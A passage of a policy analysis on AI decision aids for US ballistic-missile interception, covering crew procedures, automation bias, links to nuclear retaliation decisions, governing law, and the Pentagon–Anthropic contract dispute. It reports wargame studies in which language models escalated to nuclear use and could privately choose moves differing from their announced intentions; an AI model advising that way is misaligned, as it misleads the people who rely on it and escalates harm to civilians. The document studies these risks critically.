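Waiting for confirmation becomes risky if the radar is broken, because confirmation might never come. Someone has to decide in advance how long operators should wait and which other sensor can substitute for the radar. Without such a rule, operators could treat the AI's recommendation as the substitute simply because it is the only new information on the screen.

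### Both recommendations agree and both are wrong

Agreement is the most dangerous of the three cases, because nothing prompts the crew to use its authority. Suppose false tracks from an exercise enter the network upstream of both programs. The programs recommend the same shots, the crew's procedure gives the same answer, and the crew has 17 minutes to find the mistake. A call to the radar sites would probably expose it, as similar checks did in 1979, but someone has to place that call even though the recommendations match.

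If both programs have chosen the same convincing decoy, the crew may have nobody to consult. The missile is real and the radars have tracked it correctly, but every source available to the crew points to the wrong object, so they cannot correct the error even though they still have time, authority and a rehearsed alternative. They could fire at a second object as a precaution if the shot doctrine allows it and there are enough interceptors.

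The Tornado crew faced a similar agreement between computer and rules. An additional program using the same broad criteria would have confirmed their mistake.

### Committing to a judgement first

One way to keep the crew's judgement independent is to hide the AI's proposal until the crew has recorded its own choice of object and number of interceptors. In the example, the proposal would stay off the screen at minute 7 because the crew has not finished its recommendation. The delay would be short if the crew were nearly done, but a slow crew could receive the advice too late to use it.

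In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this method and others with 199 participants, who had to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Designs that made people think before accepting the AI's advice reduced overreliance, compared with designs that only displayed the advice and an explanation. Participants most disliked the designs that were most effective, so a GMD crew might press to have them removed after a few exercises.

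Crews that commit to an answer before seeing the AI's proposal may still abandon a correct one. Clinicians in the throat-disease experiment also answered first, and some gave up correct answers after wrong advice. But committing first leaves a record, so instructors can see after an exercise whether the crew was right before it changed its mind.

### Displaying reasons and uncertainty

Showing people the reasons for an AI's advice does not necessarily help them use it better. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on three tasks in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. People and AI together performed no better with explanations than without them.

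The kind of reason the AI gives the crew probably matters. A fluent paragraph from the language model in the parallel proposal would mainly explain why the plan makes sense if the classifier is right. It would be more useful to show which radar supplied the measurements, how old they are and what score the second-best object received. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49, for example, would show the crew that the choice was close. The scores would also need checking against known cases.

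The Vincennes incident is a good argument for showing measurements clearly, but too many warnings can also confuse operators. Kahn and colleagues describe Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot shut off and the pilots received many alerts that obscured what was happening. They also mention a badly designed menu that contributed to a false public alert of a ballistic missile attack on Hawaii. GMD crews would need to try any new display under realistic pressure, because a screen that looks clear in an office may be confusing during a missile attack.

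### A written rule for disagreements

A rule can settle beforehand what the crew would otherwise have to argue about. For the case where the AI recommends holding fire, it might read:

1. Stop the launch sequence for no more than two minutes.
2. Ask the radar operators about both objects.
3. If their data does not support the AI, fire as fire control recommended.

This example gives the crew time and a place to look for other information, though the right limit would depend on classified details. It would not help if the radar operators' answer came from the same classification that had caused one of the programs to err.

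The nearest practical evidence comes from airliners. Airbus generally sets hard limits that stop the pilot from flying the aircraft outside its safe range, while Boeing sets soft limits that the pilot can override. Kahn and colleagues note that both manufacturers have good safety records, and conclude that either approach can work if the company applies and communicates it consistently.

Boeing departed from this principle with the 737 Max. It added software called MCAS to keep the aircraft stable. Pilots could override MCAS, but Boeing did not explain the change properly. Two crashes killed 346 people. Similarly, a rule requiring a second look did not prevent the Patriot director's mistaken order when he failed to take account of the operating mode. A GMD rule should therefore specify both whose recommendation prevails and what the software will do while people are deciding.

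### Training with an aid that sometimes fails

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated industrial process to test whether experiencing an aid's failures makes people more careful. Participants who had seen the aid fail occasionally in training later checked its advice more thoroughly. This reduced the risk but did not remove it, and the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 24 participants.

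Drawing on his experience with Patriot, Hawley argues that crews need difficult cases that teach them when to trust the system, not just repetition until they pass. A crew that has learned only a fixed drill can fail in unfamiliar conditions, just as an algorithm can. This complicates training for a standard procedure, whose value comes partly from repetition. Instructors could keep the steps the same but change the evidence, for example by having the AI choose a decoy in one exercise and correctly contradict fire control in the next.

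The failures should not be so frequent that crews learn to ignore the aid, and they should not follow a recognisable pattern. Tests of Aegis before the Vincennes accident were too predictable, because crews could often work out the direction and timing of a simulated threat from how the test was run.

After 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot operators how to question the system's classifications, but Hawley writes that the Army did not substantially lengthen the training. The Army also moved soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In 2010 DOT&E found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' capabilities and training. According to Hawley, crews in later tests of software upgrades still made errors like those of 2003 when events did not go as expected.

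Ding would involve operators earlier, while engineers can still change the design. In the programmes behind the Vincennes and Patriot accidents, developers received most user feedback near the end, when major changes were expensive. He contrasts this with air traffic planning software used in the 2021 Kabul evacuation, whose developers worked with users throughout and fixed an outage within 12 hours. But he doubts that such continuous changes suit nuclear command and control.

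### When there is too little time for people

In some missile attacks, a person who approves individual shots has no useful role. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that defending against a large ballistic missile attack requires a high level of automation. People who intervened too often could be overwhelmed and let missiles through. A supporter of automation could add that when software makes better decisions than people, a human check may introduce more errors than it removes. Wood and colleagues cite Fritz (2024), who offers a general defence of deferring to decision aids under certain conditions.

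Too much human control can also disable a defence. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force prohibited Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for seeking approval to be practical, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

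This argument is convincing when a crew has one minute, but the crew in the example still has about 17 minutes when the AI's proposal appears. It can check whether a track comes from an exercise, whether two sensors have reported separately and whether the program has left out a known fault. These checks take minutes, don't require the crew to calculate trajectories faster than the software, and concern errors the software may be unable to detect.

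Automated decisions still depend on human judgement. The people who wrote Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles effectively decided what it would treat as an attack, long before the Tornado appeared and without knowing its flight path or the state of its IFF.

A salvo would leave operators less time to resolve a disagreement between procedure and AI. If North Korea launched ten missiles less than a minute apart, their 19-minute firing windows would together cover at most about 28 minutes. A crew handling the missiles one at a time would have less than three minutes for each, including any time spent comparing its procedure with the AI's advice. People would therefore have to exercise most of their control beforehand, by choosing how many interceptors to reserve, which places to defend first and when the software must stop.

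## How advice on interception can affect a decision to retaliate

While the crew at Fort Greely decides which object to shoot at, the president is on a conference call about the same missile. Nuclear orders travel through NC3, so the parallel proposal cannot start a nuclear strike by itself, but it could influence the president's decision. Officials might repeat its estimate of the chance of interception, or Russia might misread the launch of interceptors it recommends. A more general planning tool might propose options that go beyond defence.

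### What the president hears about the interception

Suppose the AI's plan gives a salvo of four interceptors a 96 per cent chance of success, and somebody repeats that figure on the call with the president. We are assuming that the figure reaches the president, because we found no public account of whether interception estimates do, or in what form. The assumption is plausible because one officer commands both NORAD and Northern Command, and any president would ask whether the missile can be stopped.

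The estimated chance of interception could push the president towards waiting or attacking. A president who expects Los Angeles to survive has a good reason to wait, while one who expects to lose the city may want to destroy North Korea's other missiles before they launch. But a high estimate can make an attack more tempting, because North Korea's retaliation then looks survivable. The Carnegie Endowment's warning about President Trump's 97 per cent claim concerned this danger.

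In the earlier illustrations, the same four interceptors had only a 48 per cent chance of success, not 96, if the system picked the right object half the time. Now suppose the president is considering a strike on North Korea's remaining launchers, and advisers expect five missiles to survive it and head for American cities. If the defence stops each missile with a probability of 96 per cent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.96^5, or 18 per cent. At 48 per cent, it is 97 per cent. (This treats the missiles as independent and allows four interceptors for each.)

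The crew might well fire the same four interceptors whichever estimate of the chance of interception was right, but the difference could affect whether the president attacks. An estimate good enough for choosing a salvo may therefore be far too uncertain for a nuclear decision. An officer could reduce the danger by giving the president a range and the reason for it, such as "between 50 and 95 per cent, because we may be aiming at a decoy".

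### Interceptors on Russian radar

Defense One's *If North Korea Fires an ICBM, the US Might Have to Shoot* (2017) warned that an interception would probably happen within range of Russian radar, and possibly over Russia. General Lori Robinson, who then led NORAD and Northern Command, said, "It's something we're aware of."

The article assumes a path over the North Pole, but the shortest path in the example, from Pyongyang to Los Angeles, reaches only about 55° north. It crosses Sakhalin and southern Kamchatka in Russia's Far East and then the North Pacific, so the collision would more likely happen over the ocean. Interceptors from Alaska would still fly west or south-west to meet the warhead, roughly in Russia's direction, and any that missed would keep going.

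The Daily Beast's *How a North Korean Missile Could Accidentally Trigger a US-Russia Nuclear War* argues that a Russian radar operator under stress might mistake such an interceptor for an ICBM. It adds that Russia's warning network missed a North Korean space launch in 2009. If that happened again, Russian officers could see the interceptors without having seen the missile they were meant to hit. Russia later built a radar to cover North Korea better, but the article says it may not work well.

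Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, disagrees. In comments reproduced in PONARS Eurasia's *Podvig*, he says an unexpected launch from Alaska would probably set off an alarm, but he sees no reason to think Russia would fail to identify it. His view is more convincing for a salvo of four, because four missiles could not disarm Russia and its officers would have little reason to hurry. However, they would already be distrustful. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Russia and China have long suspected that American defences are meant to counter their own ICBMs.

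The risk would grow if the president also ordered a nuclear strike with land-based missiles, because the shortest path from the silos in Montana to North Korea crosses Russia's Far East. Russian officers who had just identified one group of rockets as harmless would see a second group, armed with nuclear warheads. The president could avoid this by using submarines or bombers, or by waiting.

An AI that ranks plans only by the chance of destroying the warhead would not account for how a salvo of interceptors looks to Russia. Developers could add a rule that favours launches from California when two plans are about equally good. Officials could also telephone Moscow before the first launch. However, Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews, so a warning phoned to Moscow might not reach them in time either.

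### A planning tool with a wider menu

The optimiser in the example can only combine interceptor shots, so a nuclear strike can never appear on its list. A language model that drafts options has no such limit unless its developers impose one. If a staff officer asked it "How should the United States respond to this missile?", the model might list an interception, an air strike on the launch site and a nuclear threat in the same format.

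This could happen even if nobody connected AI to NC3. Shanahan thinks the risk that general language models pose to nuclear decisions is underestimated, and more immediate than the models' distance from the nuclear forces suggests. US federal agencies are already trying them out, and an analyst could use one to write a summary that ends up in a nuclear assessment with no mention that a model helped write it.

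### The argument for keeping the aids apart

Critics of AI in nuclear decisions can draw on these links to argue for separation. Shanahan comes closest to making the full argument, which has three premises:

1. Interception and retaliation depend on the same data in the same minutes, so advice on one will reach the people deciding the other.
2. AI advice in nuclear crises is unstable or tends towards escalation.
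3. Leaders may rely on this advice, perhaps without knowing that it came from an AI.

The conclusion is that governments should keep such aids away from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The first premise is right about the data, because GMD and NORAD rely on many of the same satellites and radars.

It is less certain that the decisions on interception and retaliation would be made in the same few minutes, because a president facing a single warhead can wait until the next day to decide on retaliation. The two decisions have to overlap only in a much larger attack, which GMD could not stop anyway.

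A supporter of AI could add that sharing information makes early retaliation less likely. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the view that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and so give leaders more time to think. A working defence would also help. If the interceptors will probably save Los Angeles, the president loses little by waiting for the result, which fits the Heritage Foundation's claim that missile defence gives leaders time and options. Shanahan accepts that better warning could be stabilising, but he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly shortens the time for nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in launching weapons.

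This objection is a strong argument against withholding the chance of interception from the president, who might then assume the worst and act sooner. It is a weaker argument against separating the software, because an officer can report the chance of interception without giving the president's staff a tool that proposes responses. The calming effect also depends on an honest estimate. If the president waited because of an estimated 96 per cent chance of interception and Los Angeles was then destroyed, the president might disregard the next estimate.

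### Early experiments with language models

The claim that AI advice is unstable or escalatory rests mainly on simulated crises, an approach established by two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented nations in wargames. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered the models' answers.

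The models in both studies are now well out of date. Two studies from 2026 tested newer ones.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The three models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

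Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the models only descriptions of the options, but assigned each option a number, up to 1,000, to measure escalation.

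The program also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the model that had made the original choice was told that the change was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The results for each model show how often it reached a given level or went beyond it:

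| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model took part in only 14 matches, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7 per cent in the last column is one case and 14 per cent is two. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one of its two cases and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and an accident raised each to all-out war.

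Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them in any game. The opponent reduced its level of force after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline, which is the result most relevant to a missile with a half-hour flight. A developer who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious, because in those games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and its median peak on Payne's scale was 175. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and its median peak was 900.

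Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines had different scenarios from those without. His deadlines also differed from the one in the example. A side that was behind when time ran out lost, so a desperate gamble could help it, whereas a president gains nothing by ordering a nuclear strike before minute 30.

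The instructions also encouraged aggression. Some players read that their opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this sentence as a reason to press its advantage. Payne also designed one of the two leaders to be willing to take risks. The high rates of nuclear use therefore show how the models played these roles, and a model asked for sober advice might behave quite differently.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

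Jensen and colleagues asked for advice directly. They work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which markets military planning software. Their benchmark contains 151 short scenarios by experts in international relations, and 76 of these concern escalation in a crisis. For each of the 76, a model had to recommend one of five options:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
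- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

Jensen and colleagues turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country received the advice and adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers. The models came from American and Chinese companies and included GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used.

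The models' answers were far less aggressive than in Payne's games. The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Fewer than 2 per cent of each model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons, and none of Claude's did.

More worryingly, a model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. An adviser who asked only once would not know whether the answer was typical.

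Some of this variation comes from the test itself, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation. An option's position in the list had only a small effect on the models' choices, so the shuffling probably explains little. A developer could reduce the randomness, but this would only make the model repeat one answer more reliably, whether or not it was a good one. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

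Averaged over all the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 per cent when the advice was for North Korea and 10 per cent when it was for the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than a bias. For three of the eight models, the share rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when the text said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. An officer describing a missile heading for Los Angeles might well use similar wording.

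Jensen and colleagues also repeated some of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Across all subjects, the models used it 40 times to propose something of their own, and only one of those proposals had a nuclear element. The sample is small, but it suggests that a tool may recommend nuclear threats mainly because someone put them on its list of options.

### What the simulations cannot show about an interception aid

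In both 2026 studies, the models read descriptions of political crises and chose policies. They were not given radar tracks or asked to find a warhead among decoys or calculate when to launch an interceptor, so neither study tested anything like the optimiser in the example. The optimiser compares launch times and does not choose whether to threaten North Korea, so a tendency to escalate in Payne's games is not evidence about the shots it would recommend. Its recommendations may still be dangerously wrong, but for the same reasons that classifiers and estimates of hit probability can be.

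The evidence applies more directly to the language model that explains the optimiser's proposal. How it would answer questions about nuclear strategy would not matter if it only described the proposal, but it could soon be giving advice on retaliation if officers could type in further questions.

The studies also do not compare the models with people. Jensen and colleagues did not put their scenarios to human experts, who might disagree with each other or with their own earlier answers. People can be aggressive in wargames too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite games in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. These figures cannot be compared directly with the models' rates because the crises were different.

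The multiple-choice format also left out some of a president's most sensible options, such as asking for more information, consulting allies or sending a private message. In the example, a president should probably do all three before minute 30.

Finally, both studies ended with the model's answer. No leader read the advice and then made a decision, so the studies cannot show whether bad advice would lead to a bad decision. The companies have since released newer models, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested.

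There is therefore good evidence that general language models give unstable or escalatory advice when they choose between political and military options, but this has not been shown for an aid designed only for interception.

### Whether leaders would rely on the advice

A Soviet program called VRYAN was designed to estimate the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that its estimates were biased because Soviet officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. This bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher alert during a NATO exercise. The program was dangerous even without control of any weapons, because it made the leaders' fears look like the result of a calculation. A 96 per cent figure could do the same for a president's confidence.

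Psychology gives a similar reason for concern. In their workshop report, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, Pogrebna and Paul warn that decision aids, though meant to offer speed and precision, add biases such as automation bias to the mental shortcuts that people already take in a crisis.

The main objection is that people in the nuclear forces don't trust AI. The Institute for Security and Technology heard this in its work on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which included the April 2025 workshop in Washington, whose participants included staff from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir. The institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, says in *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) that NC3 operators are reluctant to add powerful new tools because they don't trust them and doubt the quality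 of the data. But he also expects AI to "seep into" many parts of nuclear command over time, including the development of courses of action.

Operators' distrust of AI protects them only when they know it has been used. They may refuse a product labelled as AI and still use a report that an analyst in another department wrote with an AI tool.

The workshop itself produced few public findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* sets out four imaginary worlds, which the participants discussed:

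| World | Role of AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread but regulated; AI may refine response options but not recommend nuclear targets |
| AI Arms Race | Widespread, with no agreed controls |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Limited to support work such as logistics and maintenance |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the United States and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea |

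The document lists the questions for the participants but not their answers, so it is not evidence that any of these worlds is likely or safe. It is more useful for showing how hard the boundary is to draw. In the first world, where AI supports decisions, an AI's interception estimate could probably go to the president. In the human-controlled world, the rules would probably prevent this, since people prepare all high-level intelligence. Even there, the document describes a worry that AI has gradually entered the filtering of intelligence without anyone fully understanding the effects.

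Schwartz and Horowitz's own experiments concern a more extreme use of AI, in which a computer launches the weapons. They asked two groups of the British public, about 1,860 people in all, and 117 members of parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear strike if NATO intervened with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version President Putin would order the strike, and in the other a computer would launch it automatically.

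In the first public survey, people put the chance of a Russian strike about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic. The members of parliament saw no significant difference in that chance, but were about 9 points less willing to defy the automated threat. These results suggest that a government might automate its nuclear weapons to frighten its opponents, even if automation makes accidents more likely. The surveys do not show how a president would react to advice from an interception aid.

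### What separation would mean in the example

The argument applies most strongly to a general planning tool that can cover both interception and retaliation, and much less to an optimiser that only schedules interceptors. Experts may be moving towards a similar distinction between uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting, held with the Future of Life Institute, whose participants saw considerable room for policies to limit the risks of AI in NC3, but also areas where AI could help.

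In the example, developers could restrict the tool to a fixed list of defensive actions and prevent its language model from answering questions about anything else. Testers could check this fairly easily by seeing whether a forbidden option ever appeared. An officer would still tell the president the estimated chance of interception, and could explain the assumptions behind it.

Shanahan proposes that officials should have to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear courses of action. He also wants the armed forces to map in peacetime how AI in neighbouring systems could influence nuclear decisions, because there may be no time to ask during a crisis. A similar disclosure rule for interception advice would require the officer on the call to say that the 96 per cent came from an AI and whether GMD's own software agreed. This would take one sentence, but the officer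 could say it only if everyone who passed on the figure also passed on its source.

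## Who may decide what the AI does: law, military policy and suppliers' terms

For the parallel proposal, a rule requiring officers to disclose AI-generated figures could come from Congress, the Pentagon or the company that supplies the model. Governments have promised several times to keep people in control of launching nuclear weapons. Those promises hardly apply to the crew at Fort Greely or to the software that advises it, because a GMD interceptor carries no nuclear weapon.

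| Rule or pledge | Launching nuclear weapons | Firing interceptors | Advice from an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Yes | No | Only if it compromises nuclear safeguards |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| French-British pledge | Yes | No | Yes, if critical to the leader's decision |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes, but not binding | No | Partly, because it covers all of NC3 |
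| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | A separate policy requires a human in the loop | Yes | Not clearly |

### What governments have promised about nuclear launch

Congress made the American pledge in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, whose text AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces. It declared as US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and named three things to protect:

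- "the functionality of weapons systems"
- "the validation of communications from command authorities", meaning checks that an order is genuine
- "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons

The section is in force, but it sets no penalty, requires no reports and puts no official in charge of compliance. Its first half is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force. In it, Congress welcomes AI in early-warning networks and planning if particular care is taken to protect strategic weapons.

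Section 1638 calls for human action in carrying out the president's decision, but does not limit what AI may contribute to the decision itself. A president could read an AI's recommendation and order a strike, and officers could carry out the order by hand, arguably without departing from the section. Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the section, makes a broader claim in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, saying that the policy keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control".

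Brief searches found no successor to this clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes an act with a subtitle on AI. The research group LawAI highlights the act's steering committee on future AI, framework for assessing models and policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. The House version of the next act, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), left committee in June 2026.

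On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is a political statement, so either government could abandon it without breaking a treaty. France and Britain have made a broader promise to maintain human control and involvement in actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Because this covers informing decisions, the same promise from the United States would require people to stay involved in producing an interception estimate that was critical to the president's decision.

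The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes both pledges. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications as a whole, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*) note that none of the nuclear weapon states supported it. Such resolutions are recommendations, so it would not bind those states even if they had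 supported it.

Three of the states that opposed the resolution had made pledges of their own, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote for automated launch. The United States objected to the UN's role when it explained its opposition to a companion resolution on military AI, saying it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

In February 2026, a senior defence official said it was still Pentagon policy to keep a person in the loop whenever the United States decides whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. In the same article, Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, responds that a human presence is not enough, because the question is how far AI will affect that person's decision.

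ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu, says that 75 states called for full human control over nuclear weapons at the first review conference of the treaty banning them. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons

Interceptors come under a different rule, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

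The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself, and it still counts as autonomous if a person supervises it and can stop it. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

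Supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot and Aegis can qualify in their automatic modes.

An exemption for local defence covers GMD less clearly, because GMD defends a whole country. GMD may not need an exemption, because the holder of engagement authority approves fire at one particular missile, which looks like an operator selecting a target. But the software and the kill vehicle then pick one object out of the cloud around the warhead, and in the example, fire control and the AI disagree about that choice. Whether a person who approved fire at the missile has also "selected" the object is open to interpretation.

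An aid that only gives advice is not a weapon, so the directive would reach the parallel proposal only if the Pentagon treated it as part of GMD. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, want to close this kind of gap. They propose extra oversight for a system that meets two criteria:

1. It depends on machine learning that brings specific risks, such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar conditions.
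2. It contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a person oversees it.

The parallel proposal meets the first criterion because it has a classifier. It may not meet the second, since "lethal force" normally means force against people and an interceptor strikes an unmanned warhead. But bad advice could still contribute to the loss of a city. If regulators adopted these criteria, they would have to say whether they counted only the harm a weapon does or also the harm it fails to prevent.

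Brief searches found no confirmed revision of Directive 3000.09 in 2026, but related policy is changing. In June, President Trump issued a memorandum to speed up the use of AI across national security agencies. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum replaces a Biden-era one and requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued for updating the definitions, on the grounds that nobody could agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

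The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets has gone further. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that a revision approved in April without public disclosure describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The passage on autonomy is in a chapter about the future, so it doesn't change GMD's procedure. However, GMD's software already launches interceptors under human monitoring once weapons free is in force.

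### Could the military use Claude to stop a missile?

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, used the example of a missile attack to argue that these restrictions were unreasonable.

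Albergotti published the first account, and the Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer followed within days. Michael gave his own version on a podcast in March 2026, and the Associated Press reported it in *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, published in SecurityWeek.

| Who gives the account | When | Missile | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
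| People familiar with the administration, in Albergotti | Early December 2025 | Several hypersonic missiles | Check with Anthropic during the attack |
| Sources familiar with Anthropic's view, in Albergotti | Same exchange | Same | Offered an exception for missile defence |
| A defence official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | January 2026 | One ICBM | Call us and we'd work it out |
| Emil Michael, in SecurityWeek | During three months of talks | One Chinese hypersonic missile, with 90 seconds to respond | Agreed to an exception |

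Anthropic said the story that Amodei told officials to telephone was "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of its proposed contract "would enable our models to support missile defense and similar uses". At a meeting with Defense Secretary Hegseth on 24 February, Amodei reportedly repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence. Automating missile defence goes beyond the parallel proposal, which automates only advice.

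Among these sources, Michael is the only named participant in the talks, and on the central point his account is closer to Anthropic's than to the anonymous official's. He recalled the company saying, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that." He put several scenarios to the company, so the accounts may describe different conversations. They do not prove what Amodei said in any one meeting, but both sides describe an offer to allow missile defence.

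Michael objected to having to ask Anthropic for exceptions. After the missile scenario, he raised one involving a drone swarm, and Anthropic offered another exception. He concluded that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic kept the general restriction on the grounds that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

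The disagreement is about who should bear the burden of an unforeseen use. If the supplier grants exceptions, the military has to ask for permission and may ask too late, whereas a general permission requires the supplier to trust officials not to use the model for something it does badly. But the need to intercept an ICBM is foreseeable, so one sentence in a contract could settle whether the model may be used for it years before a launch.

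### The ultimatum and the two court cases

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). He also said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei refused the day before the deadline, saying the proposed compromise contained wording that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

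On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising the later court opinion, dates the formal decision to 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

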